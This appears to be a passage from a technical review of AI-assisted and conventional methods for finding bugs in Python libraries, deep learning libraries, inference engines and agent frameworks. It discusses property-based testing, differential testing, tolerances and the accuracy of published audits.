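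General knowledge worked less well on `easter`, a function in the package python-dateutil. The agent tested whether Easter always falls on a Sunday. One mode of the function gives the date in the Julian calendar, but Python works out weekdays by the Gregorian calendar. For the year 2480, this mode returned 19 April, which is a Friday in the Gregorian calendar, so the agent reported a bug. The two calendars will be 16 days apart by then, so the Julian date of 19 April is 5 May in the Gregorian calendar, a Sunday. The function's Orthodox mode returned 5 May, and the agent reported that as a bug too, on the false premise that Easter can't fall in May. Its suggested patch would have made the function reject both correct dates.

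### From Python packages to inference engines

Python packages are easy to test because a test can call their functions directly. Naziri and colleagues chose ten programs of five kinds to find out whether the approach works on other software. Four are AI infrastructure: the deep learning libraries PyTorch and JAX, and the inference engines vLLM and SGLang. The others are two databases (PostgreSQL and ArangoDB), two compilers (GCC and Clang) and two system programs (OpenSSH and the job scheduler cronie).

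Naziri and colleagues sampled 30 documented features of each program, such as a function or a configuration option, and gave them to Agentic-PBT and Proptest-AI. They ran each tool once with Claude Opus 5 and once with GLM-5.3-Flash, a much cheaper open-weight model. The databases, compilers and system programs also needed a harness, a short piece of code that starts the program, passes it an input and returns the output. The researchers wrote three harnesses, one per kind of program, in about half an hour each. The harnesses don't specify what the output should be, so the model still had to write every property, generator and oracle.

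With Opus 5, Agentic-PBT wrote 2,352 tests, about a third as many as Proptest-AI, but its tests covered more branches (alternative paths through the code) on seven of the ten programs. On the four AI programs, they covered 33% to 136% more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Agentic-PBT had higher branch coverage on all ten programs. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of running the tests, because Agentic-PBT also reads the source code and Proptest-AI does not.

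Some documented behaviour is hard to test because a program's output doesn't reveal it. The manual for cronie defines which lines of its configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't report how it has read a given line. Agentic-PBT got around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. Its test wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question, so cronie raised an error only if it read that line as another setting. The model had to supply the knowledge of this limit, which is unrelated to the property being tested.

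### Where the properties come from

Naziri and colleagues traced the properties of 500 Agentic-PBT tests to their sources. Claude Opus 5.5 looked for the passage that states each property, and a Google model independently labelled 100 of the tests.

| Programs | Property stated in documentation | Property stated in code |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 78% | 14% |
| Inference engines | 56% | 38% |
| The other four kinds | 78–89% | 8–14% |

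(Documentation includes docstrings, and most of the remaining properties had no clear source. The two models agreed on the type of source for only 75% of the tests they both labelled, so the percentages are approximate.)

The inference engines stand out, probably because many of their sampled features are internal components, such as SGLang's `Siglip2Encoder`, which developers tend to document sparsely. The agent then has to infer the intended behaviour from the code it's testing. Such a test can reveal inconsistencies between two parts of an engine, but it passes if the engine does the wrong thing consistently.

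Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, measured how much the source of the properties matters by running two testing agents on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One agent had to write its first properties from the requirements before it could open the code. The other, an adaptation of Agentic-PBT, received only the code. The first agent found 126 candidate bugs and the second found 113, with 70 in common. Nearly half of the bugs that only the code-based agent found involved badly handled input, such as a malformed quantity that crashed a shopping cart. Those that only the requirements-based agent found were mostly faulty logic or mishandled changes of state. In a photo-sharing application, for example, a request to follow a private account stayed pending after the account became public.

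One bug that both agents found shows the risk of having no outside reference. In a chat application modelled on Discord, the requirements let a member with the right permission remove another member of equal rank. The code that carried out removals followed this rule, but the code that decided whether to show the removal button didn't. The code-based agent tested only whether the two parts were consistent, and its proposed fix changed the correct part to match the faulty one.

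A reviewing model accepted these candidate bugs, but people checked only 25 of them. The applications also had unusually thorough requirements. When Shukla and colleagues repeated the comparison on ordinary Python libraries and gave both agents the documentation, 84% of the bugs found were common to both. PyTorch and JAX are more like those libraries, so the order of reading probably matters less there, as long as the agent has the documentation. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) kept the tester and its budget fixed and changed only whether the tester saw the specification. With the specification, it caught more real bugs and raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that the inference engines' thin documentation weakens the tests as well as inconveniencing users.

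### Inputs that never reach the fault

A test with the right property still misses a bug if its generator never produces an input that triggers it. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, chosen so that random inputs would almost never expose them. They gave nine models the documentation and asked for property-based tests. The models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. In a sample of the failures, the generator was the cause in 62% of cases. Half of these generators filtered out the inputs that would have exposed the bug, and the other half drew values from too narrow a range. One bug, in a library for the configuration format TOML, appears only if a file splits one table into at least three sections with other material in between. None of the models found this bug in at least two out of three runs.

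Agentic-PBT instructs its agent to miss some valid inputs rather than include invalid ones, which prevents false alarms but makes this kind of mistake more likely. On PyTorch's `torch.fft.ifftshift`, which rearranges the entries of an array, the agent reported a failure when a call gave no dimensions to rearrange, but the final version of its test no longer generates such calls. The test therefore passes on the faulty function, which is why Naziri and colleagues recommend evaluating an agent's reports along with its tests.

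### Coverage, crashes and wrong results

Fuzzers, which bombard a program with generated inputs and usually watch for crashes, have had years of work on reaching unusual code. Naziri and colleagues compared Agentic-PBT with fuzzers made for particular programs, giving each tool 12 hours on 20 processor cores:

| Program | Strongest specialised fuzzer | Agentic-PBT's branch coverage, relative to the fuzzer |
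|---|---|---|
| PyTorch (50 functions) | FlashFuzz | 110% |
| PostgreSQL | SQLancer | 85% |
| GCC and Clang | MetaMut | 73–79% |

The PyTorch result is the fairest comparison because every tool tested the same 50 functions. On the other programs, Agentic-PBT had tests for only 30 features, while the fuzzers could test the whole program. The study included no fuzzer for inference engines, so we don't know how the agent's coverage of vLLM and SGLang compares with a fuzzer's.

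Coverage measures only which code ran. In a longer bug hunt across 742 features, Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs, 116 of them in the four AI programs. Maintainers have confirmed bugs in all ten programs. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions, and the other 156 were wrong results. In ArangoDB, for example, replacing text within an empty string returned a null value instead of an empty string. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed all 156 wrong results, however much code it covered. But on the compilers, MetaMut found 23 crashes that Agentic-PBT missed, and Agentic-PBT found four others.

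Documentation can also help a fuzzer choose its inputs, even when it doesn't supply a full property to test. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (Duan, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used a model to turn the documentation of 7,718 functions in 12 libraries into machine-readable descriptions of their parameters. In 40% of the functions, one input constrains another, for example because two arrays must have the same shape. When the fuzzer ignored these constraints, the share of valid inputs for those functions fell from over 95% to between 32% and 52%.

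The fuzzer checks only for crashes and for results that are infinite or not a number when they shouldn't be, so it would miss a result that is wrong but finite. It found a fault in SciPy's `i0`, a mathematical function that returned infinity for the input 713.0, even though the true value, about 6.71 × 10³⁰⁷, is within the range of the number format. Six other libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, had the same fault.

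### Testing agent frameworks

Agent frameworks add two difficulties. Their functions often take complex objects, such as messages, tools or whole configurations, and the validation library Pydantic rejects most random attempts to build one. And when a framework raises an error, the cause may be a bug or a mistake by the caller. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tackles both problems with a tool that tested 612 classes and functions in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI.

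LogicHunter extracts the type definitions, docstrings and source code of each target, and collects examples from public projects that use the framework. The types define which values are valid, but not which objects a developer has to create first, or in what order. A model combines the extracted material and the examples into a script, and a second agent repairs scripts that fail. A third agent writes variants with unusual but valid inputs. Without the examples from public projects, the number of working scripts fell from 4,324 to 2,074.

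The variants also contain probes, which check the model's predictions, such as that a field will survive a conversion. Because a prediction may be wrong, a failed probe suggests a fault but doesn't prove one. LogicHunter discards tests that pass, so it can detect a silent fault only if a probe fails. Of the 40,362 tests it generated, 11,181 failed. After it removed duplicates and failures caused by errors in the tests themselves, 3,259 were left to investigate.

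Another model, GPT-5-mini, acts as the oracle for these. It can search the documentation, look up the source code of any class or function, and run code it writes. It must gather evidence for several rounds before giving a verdict. It keeps its notes from each round but drops old tool output to save space in its context. When Long and colleagues took away the search and execution tools, the oracle recognised half as many real faults.

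The verdict places each failure in one of six categories:

| Category | Meaning | Counts as a bug | Bugs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal error | The implementation contains a mistake | Yes | 15 |
| Documentation mismatch | The behaviour contradicts the documentation without a crash | Yes | 10 |
| Data integrity | The code works as written but loses or alters data | Yes | 15 |
| Robustness | An undefined input causes an error | No | – |
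| Usability | The behaviour is correct but counter-intuitive | No | – |
| Misuse | The test is wrong or uses the framework in an unintended way | No | – |

Long and colleagues exclude robustness and usability problems because nearly every library has many, and reports about them would make the other reports hard to find. They accept that such problems can be worth fixing.

LogicHunter reports a failure only if four independent sessions of the oracle all classify it as a genuine bug. This is stricter than MCPGuard's majority vote, and each session gathers its own evidence instead of judging a shared slice of code. The sessions still use the same model and documentation, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. Without the unanimity rule, the oracle recognised more of the real faults but also raised many more false alarms.

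The tool found 40 previously unknown bugs, 32 of which raised no error. Some bugs share a cause, and Long and colleagues count 32 distinct causes among the 40. The largest group, 14 bugs, affected connections to models and outside services, with symptoms including failed calls and broken streaming. Four others affected the handling of tool calls and outputs, where a fault can make a call disappear or corrupt its arguments.

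Existing test generators and fuzzers found no bugs in the same frameworks, partly because of their oracles and partly because their inputs rarely reached a fault. When Long and colleagues passed 506 failures from those tools through LogicHunter's oracle and checked them by hand, only one was a real bug, which LogicHunter had already found.

Only 10 of the 40 bugs contradict the documentation. The case for the other 30 is based on evidence in the code or on the general principle that software shouldn't silently lose data. The documentation still guided the choice of inputs and the investigation.

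### One bug from start to finish

LlamaIndex's `SimpleGraphStore` stores facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, and its `upsert_triplet` method adds a triplet. "Upsert" means "update or insert", so adding the same triplet twice should leave one copy. LogicHunter's test added the same triplet twice and then retrieved everything stored about its subject. The store returned two entries without any error, and a probe that expected one entry failed.

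The oracle first checked the documentation, which it judged ambiguous, and then looked up the source code. The method checked for duplicates before adding a triplet, but it stored each relation-object pair as a list and searched for it as a tuple, another Python sequence type. Python treats a list and a tuple as different even when their contents match, so the search never found a duplicate. The oracle then ran code to test this explanation and classified the fault as an internal error, because the check showed that the developers had meant to prevent duplicates.

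Long and colleagues studied a real agent system that keeps its knowledge about tools in such a store. Repeated facts would enlarge its graph and could bias the agent's choice of tools towards whatever the store contained more than once.

The developers soon fixed the bug. In LlamaIndex's current code, the method converts the stored lists to tuples before comparing them. Its docstring is just "Add triplet", so a tester with only that description could have guessed the rule from the method's name but couldn't have confirmed it.

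## How can two runs expose a fault when no single answer is correct?

When a docstring is as short as "Add triplet", or when the output is a chatbot's reply, a tester may not know the right answer for any given input. But the tester can still run the software twice and check whether the two results are related as they should be. People tested databases and compilers this way long before language models existed, and some of the newest tools for AI infrastructure still do it without a language model.

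### Differential and metamorphic testing

In differential testing, both runs get the same input but use different implementations, versions or modes. If $f$ and $g$ are supposed to do the same job, the test checks that, for every valid input $x$,

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance, the largest difference that the tester accepts.

Metamorphic testing runs one program on two inputs that differ in a known way and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. With softmax, for example, adding the same number to every score should leave the output unchanged, so the scores [1, 2, 3] and [1001, 1002, 1003] must give the same result. A naive implementation fails this test because it computes $e^{1001}$, which is too large for the usual number formats. The tester can find this fault without knowing what either output should be.

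Naziri and colleagues used Agentic-PBT to write tests, 41% of which compare two runs or two implementations. The share is 51% for deep learning libraries but only 22% for inference engines. The lower figure is surprising because a model's reply is the standard example of an output with no single correct value. It is probably low because many of the tests target an engine's internal components, whose outputs are easier to check directly.

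### Three faults in inference engines

The engine tests that do compare runs include checks for three faults that developers have reported in vLLM and SGLang.

One fault concerns adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular job, such as writing database queries. vLLM's documentation explains how to load an adapter under its own name, which then appears beside the base model in the server's list of models. In the reported fault, vLLM accepted an adapter that applied only to parts of the model that the server wasn't set up to adapt. It ignored the adapter without any warning, so users who asked for the adapted model got the base model's answers. Running the same prompt with and without the adapter exposes the fault, because the two answers ought to differ. (The adapter has to be strong enough to change the answer, since a weak one may have no visible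 effect on some prompts.)

In another case, vLLM was running on an AMD graphics chip and always picked the most likely next token, so the same prompt should have produced the same reply every time. But the reply changed after vLLM had handled other people's requests.

SGLang's parsers for two DeepSeek models dropped tool calls when streamed output arrived in two pieces. DeepSeek's models write a tool call as ordinary text between special markers, and a parser in the engine turns this text into a structured request. The example in vLLM's *deepseekv32 tool parser* contains two calls in one block, for the weather in Hangzhou and in Beijing. Without streaming, the parser receives the whole block at once, but when the engine streams the text as the model generates it, the parser has to keep track of what has already arrived. After a dropped call, an agent would have continued as if the model had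 not called the tool.

For each of these checks, the language model had to devise the comparison and write the code for it. The test itself only checks whether two replies match.

### Why two correct programs can disagree

Exact comparison often works for text but rarely for numbers. The 32-bit format that deep learning libraries commonly use holds about seven significant digits, and the computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and another chip may split it differently, so two chips can return different totals even though neither has a fault.

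Testers therefore need a tolerance, but a fixed one can both miss faults and flag correct results. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001. If a correct softmax gives each of 50,000 tokens a probability of 0.00002 and a faulty one returns 0 for all of them, every difference is within that tolerance and the test misses the fault. If two correct functions add up the same long list of numbers and their totals differ by one rounding step, which is 0.0625 for 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1,000,000, the test reports a fault that doesn't exist.

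| Comparison | First result | Second result | Absolute difference | Relative difference | Verdict at a tolerance of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and faulty softmax | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.00002 | 100% | No fault (wrong) |
| Two correct sums | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.000006% | Fault (wrong) |

A relative tolerance gives the right verdict in both cases. But it fails when the correct result is close to zero, because even a tiny rounding error is then large by comparison. Numerical libraries usually combine the two kinds and accept $a$ as equal to $b$ if

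$$|a - b| \le \tau_{\mathrm{abs}} + \tau_{\mathrm{rel}}\,|b|$$

Somebody still has to choose the two numbers, and the right choice depends on the function and the number format.

Another option is to measure how much rounding error to expect. Niimi (2026), in *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range*, did this for matrix multiplication in PyTorch on Apple's graphics chips. Niimi first ran multiplications far below the size where faults were likely, compared them with a 64-bit calculation on the main processor, and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error, with a fixed minimum. When Niimi increased the size above $2^{32}$ elements (about 4.3 billion), all 11 PyTorch releases tested returned results with relative errors of more than 100% and gave no warning. In a public sentiment classifier, one oversized batch corrupted a third of the outputs, nearly all of which fell into the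 same class.

Almost any tolerance would have caught errors this large, but a test had to trigger them first. A single array of that size takes 17 GB in the 32-bit format, whereas fuzzers depend on tests that need little time and memory. Niimi used no language model and started from a single bug report.

### Comparing deep learning libraries

To compare two libraries, a tester has to find functions that do the same job, give them the same valid inputs, and decide which differences matter. A language model can help with each step, but the tools from 2026 vary widely in how much they use one. Duan and colleagues' XAMT doesn't use one. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents Centaur, which uses a language model to work out which inputs are valid. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao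 and colleagues, 2026) presents TransFuzz, which relies on a language model almost throughout.

| Tool | How it chooses what to test | Where the inputs come from | What decides whether there is a fault | Bugs or discrepancies reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAMT | List of equivalent names, compiled from documentation | Mutation, guided by the size of the disagreement | Crashes, and differences above a fixed tolerance | 72 |
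| Centaur | One function at a time | Rules proposed by a language model | Crashes and inconsistent outputs | 26 |
| TransFuzz | Similarity to functions with known bugs | Language model | Test written by a language model, which then reviews the result | 79 |

XAMT's list pairs PyTorch's `clamp` with TensorFlow's `clip_by_value`, for example, which does the same job. The tool runs each candidate pair on an ordinary input and keeps the pairs that agree, which left 2,563 functions from seven libraries in 676 groups. It then tries unusual inputs, including infinities and numbers at the edge of the valid range. Given the largest 32-bit number below 1, TensorFlow's inverse error function returned infinity instead of about 3.83. When Duan and colleagues allowed only ordinary finite inputs, the tool found 50 of its 72 discrepancies.

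They also replayed the 68 non-crash discrepancies at tolerances above and below the original 0.001. Eight disappeared at 0.01 and none at 0.0001, which suggests that most of the findings don't depend on the exact threshold. The replay included only cases that had already exceeded 0.001, so it doesn't show how many small faults that threshold hides.

Centaur is a tool for generating valid inputs. PyTorch's addition function, for example, accepts two arrays of different shapes only if the shapes are compatible, and the documentation defines "compatible" on a separate page. Some rules aren't documented. Centaur has a language model write candidate rules in a restricted logical notation, then checks them against inputs that are known to work. A solver then generates new inputs that satisfy the surviving rules. About 98% of these were valid for PyTorch, at least 28 percentage points more than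 for any other tool compared.

TransFuzz starts from old bug reports, on the theory that functions with similar purposes tend to have similar bugs. In one report, a PyTorch function that checks whether an Nvidia chip supports a certain number format raised an error on a machine without such a chip, instead of returning "False". A language model extracts from the report which function failed, under what conditions, and how to recognise the failure. TransFuzz then searches for functions that do similar work, and in this case it found the equivalent check for another type of chip. The model adapts the test to the new function. After the test has run, the model reviews the original report, the reasons for the match and the output to decide whether the result is a bug.

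In PyTorch, TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes. According to Zhang and colleagues, 74% of the silent bugs had been there for more than three years. They also transferred bug patterns from PyTorch to TensorFlow and MindSpore, another deep learning library, and found 23 more bugs, all crashes. The method therefore works for silent bugs within PyTorch, but there is less evidence that it can find them by transferring patterns from one library to another.

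### Silent errors in inference engines

Over 35% of the 929 inference-engine bugs collected by Liu and colleagues did not cause a crash. For an engine that is already installed, the share is roughly 40%, because that figure excludes the 136 bugs that occurred during set-up, 132 of which were crashes. Two people labelled the bugs by hand and agreed closely on the symptoms. The collection includes only closed reports from before December 2024, so the figures describe much older versions of the engines than those in use today.

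Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, give an example of how convincing a silent error can look. Someone orders two sandwiches at $7.50 each, two bags of chips at $1.50 each and two cookies at $1 each, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. The correct total is $29. When vLLM ran Google's Gemma 3 model, the output priced the three items correctly but gave $45 for the food and $100 for the total. Some of Gemma 3's layers are meant to consider only recent text, but vLLM applied this limit to every layer. The fault cut the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers pursued wrong explanations for months before they found it.

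Developers often investigate such errors by comparing the engine with a trusted implementation, as they did in about half of the 70 resolved cases that Gu and colleagues studied. The usual reference is Hugging Face's Transformers, a library of model implementations without most of the engines' optimisations. The comparison is slow because the two programs organise the same calculation differently. For example, vLLM combines three calculations into one component, while Transformers keeps them separate.

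Ekka automates this comparison. It runs the same prompt through both programs and records the output of every component. A language model matches the components and writes code that puts their outputs into the same form, for instance by joining the three separate outputs from Transformers. Ordinary code then computes an error ratio for each pair:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

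Here $X_T$ and $X_R$ are the outputs of the engine and the reference at the low precision normally used to save time and memory. $Y_R$ is the reference's output at full precision, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The denominator is roughly the error that rounding alone causes, so the tolerance adjusts to each component. If rounding puts the reference 0.02 away from the full-precision result, an engine that is 0.021 away has a ratio of about 1.05, which is normal, while one that is 0.2 away has a ratio of about 10.

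Ekka treats ratios above 1.5 as suspicious. In tests, 99% of the ratios for correct components were below about 1.4, while the faulty components had ratios from 3.13 to more than 1,000. A fault affects every later component, so Ekka looks for the earliest point after which the ratio stays high. A mistake in the model's conversion code usually produces a single spike instead.

Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 known errors in vLLM and SGLang. Ekka ranked the faulty component among its top three suspects 80% of the time with one attempt and 88% with five. Two general-purpose coding agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse. However, the model relied heavily on the helper tools and worked examples for the conversion step. When Gu and colleagues removed them, Ekka's single-run accuracy on a subset of nine errors fell from 84% to 39%.

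Ekka also diagnosed four errors that were still open in the two projects, and the developers confirmed all four diagnoses. One of the four is also among the 17 in the benchmark. But in each case a user had already noticed that something was wrong. Ekka locates the cause of a known error and isn't designed to search for unknown ones. It also needs the error to recur reliably, which rules out most faults that depend on the timing of requests.

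### Requests that interfere with each other

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for those timing faults. Its fuzzer, GRIEF, generates timed sequences of requests from several users at once, then varies the timing, cancels some requests and combines parts of different sequences. It can repeat a prompt under different conditions, so a change in the reply suggests a fault in the engine. GRIEF does not use a language model for the testing, although the engine runs one to produce replies.

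Rounding is a particular problem here. A tiny numerical difference can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens, and after that the rest of the reply may be completely different. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious sequence under controlled conditions and finds the first token that changed. It dismisses the change if the original token is still among the most likely candidates in the replay and

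$$\log p(\text{replay token}) - \log p(\text{original token}) < \epsilon$$

Suppose the original reply contained "63" and the replay contains "87". If the replay gives "87" a probability of 42% and "63" a probability of 41%, the change could easily be due to rounding, and GRIEF ignores it. If the probabilities are 95% and 0.1%, GRIEF reports a fault. The rule avoids many false alarms, but it would also miss a real fault that changed the answer when the two options were almost equally likely.

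Zhao and colleagues report 15 faults in vLLM and SGLang, though their breakdown by type accounts for only 13. Developers have confirmed 10. Seven of the faults let requests corrupt one another's stored data. In one test, the model had to add 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. It correctly answered 87 when the request ran alone. When a certain other request ran at the same time, it left out the 24 and answered 63, in fluent prose, in all ten trials. Changing the text of the other request didn't change the corrupted answers, so the fault seems to disturb a reply without letting an attacker choose what it says.

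Other faults affected only speed. In one experiment, a single client sent valid requests one at a time, and other users' median wait for a first token rose from 12 milliseconds to about 19 seconds. Soon they received nothing. The server reported no error, and service returned to normal once the client stopped. Checking each reply separately would have found nothing wrong with the few that arrived.

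### Which side is wrong?

When two runs disagree, somebody still has to work out which one is at fault. Duan and colleagues consult the documentation and, where possible, an independent numerical library such as NumPy or SciPy. They don't assume that the majority is right, since several libraries can make the same mistake. Ekka treats the reference as correct, so a fault in Transformers could lead it to flag a component of the engine that works properly.

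Two runs can differ without either being wrong. While XAMT was matching functions, 184 pairs ran successfully on an ordinary input but gave different results. Duan and colleagues examined them all and found none strong enough to keep as a discrepancy. Either the functions weren't true equivalents, had different defaults or accepted different inputs, or the difference was acceptable rounding. When a reply changes with other users' requests, corrupted data is a fault under any reading of the specification, but a change caused by rounding may be allowed if the engine doesn't promise identical replies under different loads. A language model can read the documentation and give an opinion on whether a difference is allowed, as it does in TransFuzz's final review, but it may repeat a misreading it made when writing the test.

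Comparison also misses any fault that both sides share. The most common comparison for deep learning libraries is between CPU and GPU results, and it appears to miss most silent bugs. Duan and colleagues replayed 50 of their discrepancies on both kinds of hardware, and the results matched every time. Zhang and colleagues say that this comparison could not have detected 96% of the silent bugs that TransFuzz found in PyTorch. These figures come from tools built to find what the comparison misses, so they show that it can miss many bugs but don't measure its value in general.

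Runs on separate machines or with separate libraries can still give the same wrong answer. Niimi repeated the matrix tests on a second Mac with a different chip, and all 6,156 results matched, including the wrong ones. SciPy's `i0` and its counterparts in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all wrongly returned infinity for the same input, so comparing any of them on that input would have shown no difference.

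## How often are the reports wrong, and how many faults are missed?

Published figures for the share of an audit's findings that are real range from under 3% to over 90%. The tools differ in quality, but much of the spread comes from counting findings at different stages. A raw candidate is a finding from the first pass, such as a failed test or a model's judgment that a clause is missing. Asking a model the same question three times and taking a vote still counts as a first pass here, because the model sees no new evidence. A filtered candidate has passed a separate check, such as a second review by a model or a run of the software. A filed report is one that the researchers have also read and decided to send to the maintainers.

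The table below sorts the main results by stage and ends, for comparison, with a tool from before language models. That tool, Pistachio, checked C programs against rules that people wrote from the protocol documents (Foster, Udrea and Lumezanu, *Rule Based Static Analysis of Network Protocol Implementations*).

| Study | Target | Model | Stage measured | Who judged | Sample size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
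| Yang and colleagues | Ten MCP SDKs | A commercial model | Raw: clauses judged missing | Two reviewers and an adjudicator | 200 flagged and 200 unflagged clauses | 86% of flags right; recall about 86% |
| Sun and colleagues | Python and TypeScript SDKs | None | Raw: schema mismatches | Their tool, by running the SDK | All 44 | 27 confirmed (61%) |
| Sun and colleagues | Python and TypeScript SDKs | GPT-5.5 | Raw: rules from the prose | Their tool, by source review and test programs | All 39 | 5 confirmed (13%) |
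| Song and colleagues | 11 protocol programs | DeepSeek R1 | Raw: suspected violations | The researchers | All 198 | 181 real (91%) |
| Naziri and colleagues | Ten programs | Claude Opus 5 | Raw: test failures | Two of the researchers | 30 of 627 | 9 real (30%) |
| Long and colleagues | Three agent frameworks | None | Raw: test failures | Two developers | 1,000 | 28 real (2.8%) |
| Long and colleagues | Three agent frameworks | GPT-5-mini | Filtered: an oracle investigates | Two developers | The same 1,000 | 91% of reports real; recall 72% |
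| Maaz and colleagues | 100 Python packages | Claude Opus 4.1 | Filtered: the agent's own reports, without the lowest-ranked fifth | Two of the researchers | 50 | 28 valid (56%) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Six protocol implementations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Filtered: the model reviews its reasoning | The researchers | All 83 | 68 real (82%) |
| Naziri and colleagues | Ten programs | Claude Opus 5 | Filed reports | Maintainers | 180 | 3 rejected, 68 undecided |
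| Foster and colleagues | SSH and RCP programs | None | Raw: warnings | Bug databases | Not stated | 38% false positives, 5% false negatives |

Two of the studies used the same tool, Agentic-PBT, but judged its output at different stages. Maaz and colleagues judged reports, which the agent writes only after it has examined a failure and concluded that the software is at fault, and found that 56% were valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%). Naziri and colleagues judged a sample of all the distinct failures that the finished tests produced in half an hour of running, including failures the agent had never seen, and found that 30% were real (95% confidence interval 17% to 48%). Applying that interval to all 627 failures gives between 104 and 300 real ones. The samples are small, and the programs and models differ, so the stage may not explain the whole gap between the two studies.

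In their longer bug hunt, Naziri and colleagues used a model to discard failures it classified as false alarms, then read and reproduced each remaining candidate themselves before reporting it. The low rejection rate in the table therefore reflects checks by both the model and the researchers.

The 56% also needs adjusting. Maaz and colleagues had a model score all 984 reports, dropped the bottom fifth and drew their sample of 50 from the rest. If none of the dropped reports was valid, the share over the whole set would be 0.8 × 56%, or 45%. The true share is probably between 45% and 56%, since the scores do help predict validity. Of the 21 reports with full marks on a later version of the scoring scheme, 18 were valid. The reviewers said they would bother the maintainers with only 16 of the 50 reports.

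### Recomputing the largest MCP audit

Yang and colleagues took the trouble to check what their tool had passed as well as what it had flagged. For each of the ten SDKs, experts reviewed 20 clauses that the tool had marked as missing and 20 that it had marked as implemented, which makes 400 judgements:

| | Really missing | Really implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as missing | 172 | 28 | 200 |
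| Not flagged | 27 | 173 | 200 |

The reported "false positive rate" of 14% is the share of flagged clauses that were wrongly flagged (28 of 200), which is one minus precision. A true false positive rate would divide by the number of clauses that the SDKs actually implement. In this sample that gives 28 of 201, also 14%, but the two rates match only because the reviewers checked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged clauses.

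The audit itself did not produce equal numbers. In the Go SDK, the tool flagged 80 clauses and passed 195, so each flagged clause in the sample stands for four clauses and each unflagged one for almost ten. Scaling up the Go sample gives:

- real omissions that the tool flagged: 80 × 18/20 = 72
- false alarms: 80 × 2/20 = 8
- omissions that it missed: 195 × 2/20 = 19.5
- clauses that it rightly passed: 195 × 18/20 = 175.5

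Recall for Go is then 72 / (72 + 19.5), or 79%, whereas Yang and colleagues print 90%. The false positive rate is 8 / (8 + 175.5), or 4%. Doing the same for every SDK and adding up the results gives about 1,109 real omissions flagged, 161 false alarms, 180 omissions missed and 1,308 clauses rightly passed:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1109}{1109+180} \approx 86\% \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{161}{161+1308} \approx 11\%$$

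Weighted precision is 87%. (These sums use the figure of 211 flagged clauses for PHP. The alternative figure of 202 changes none of the three results by as much as a percentage point.)

The averages hide a wide spread:

| SDK | Flagged clauses that were wrong | Recall, weighted | False positive rate, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 35% | 87% | 16% |
| TypeScript | 25% | 68% | 11% |
| C# | 15% | 82% | 8% |
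| PHP | 15% | 91% | 37% |
| Go | 10% | 79% | 4% |
| Java | 10% | 85% | 7% |
| Kotlin | 10% | 87% | 12% |
| Ruby | 10% | 93% | 15% |
| Rust | 10% | 93% | 7% |
| Swift | 0% | 84% | 0% |

The two error rates differ widely for PHP. Only 15% of its flags were wrong, but those false alarms amount to more than a third of the clauses the PHP SDK implements, because it implements so few.

With 20 flagged clauses per SDK, most of the ranking is noise. The 95% interval is 18% to 57% for Python's 35% and 0% to 16% for Swift's 0%, so those two probably differ. The SDKs in between could be in almost any order. The low recall for TypeScript is due to three clauses in the sample.

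### Why so few of the prose candidates survived

MCPGuard did much worse than that 86% when GPT-5.5 compared MCP's prose with the code. Sun and colleagues confirmed five of the 39 candidates it found this way: 2 of 21 in Python and 3 of 18 in TypeScript. The exact comparison with the schema did better but also raised false alarms. They confirmed 11 of its 26 candidates in Python and 16 of 18 in TypeScript.

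The first reason is that the standards of proof differ. Yang and colleagues' reviewers decided whether an SDK implements a clause, whereas MCPGuard also needs evidence that the SDK is responsible for enforcing it. MCPGuard sorts unconfirmed candidates into rejected and unverified, but Sun and colleagues give only the combined total, which is 34 for the prose. Some unverified candidates may be real, so 13% is a lower limit on how often the model was right.

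Song and colleagues' review found 181 real violations in 11 programs. When they inserted an assertion for each suspected violation and fuzzed the programs for 24 hours, at most 139 assertions fired. A strict standard that required each violation to be demonstrated in a running program would therefore have excluded at least 42 real violations, nearly a quarter. Some assertions were in code that runs only under a particular configuration. Others were behind checks that rejected the fuzzer's messages, or needed more than two parties to communicate.

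A second reason is how much code the model sees. MCPGuard gives it a slice of 4,000 characters, and the decisive check can lie outside that slice, as it did for the initialization rule. Yang and colleagues' tool can keep searching for the check.

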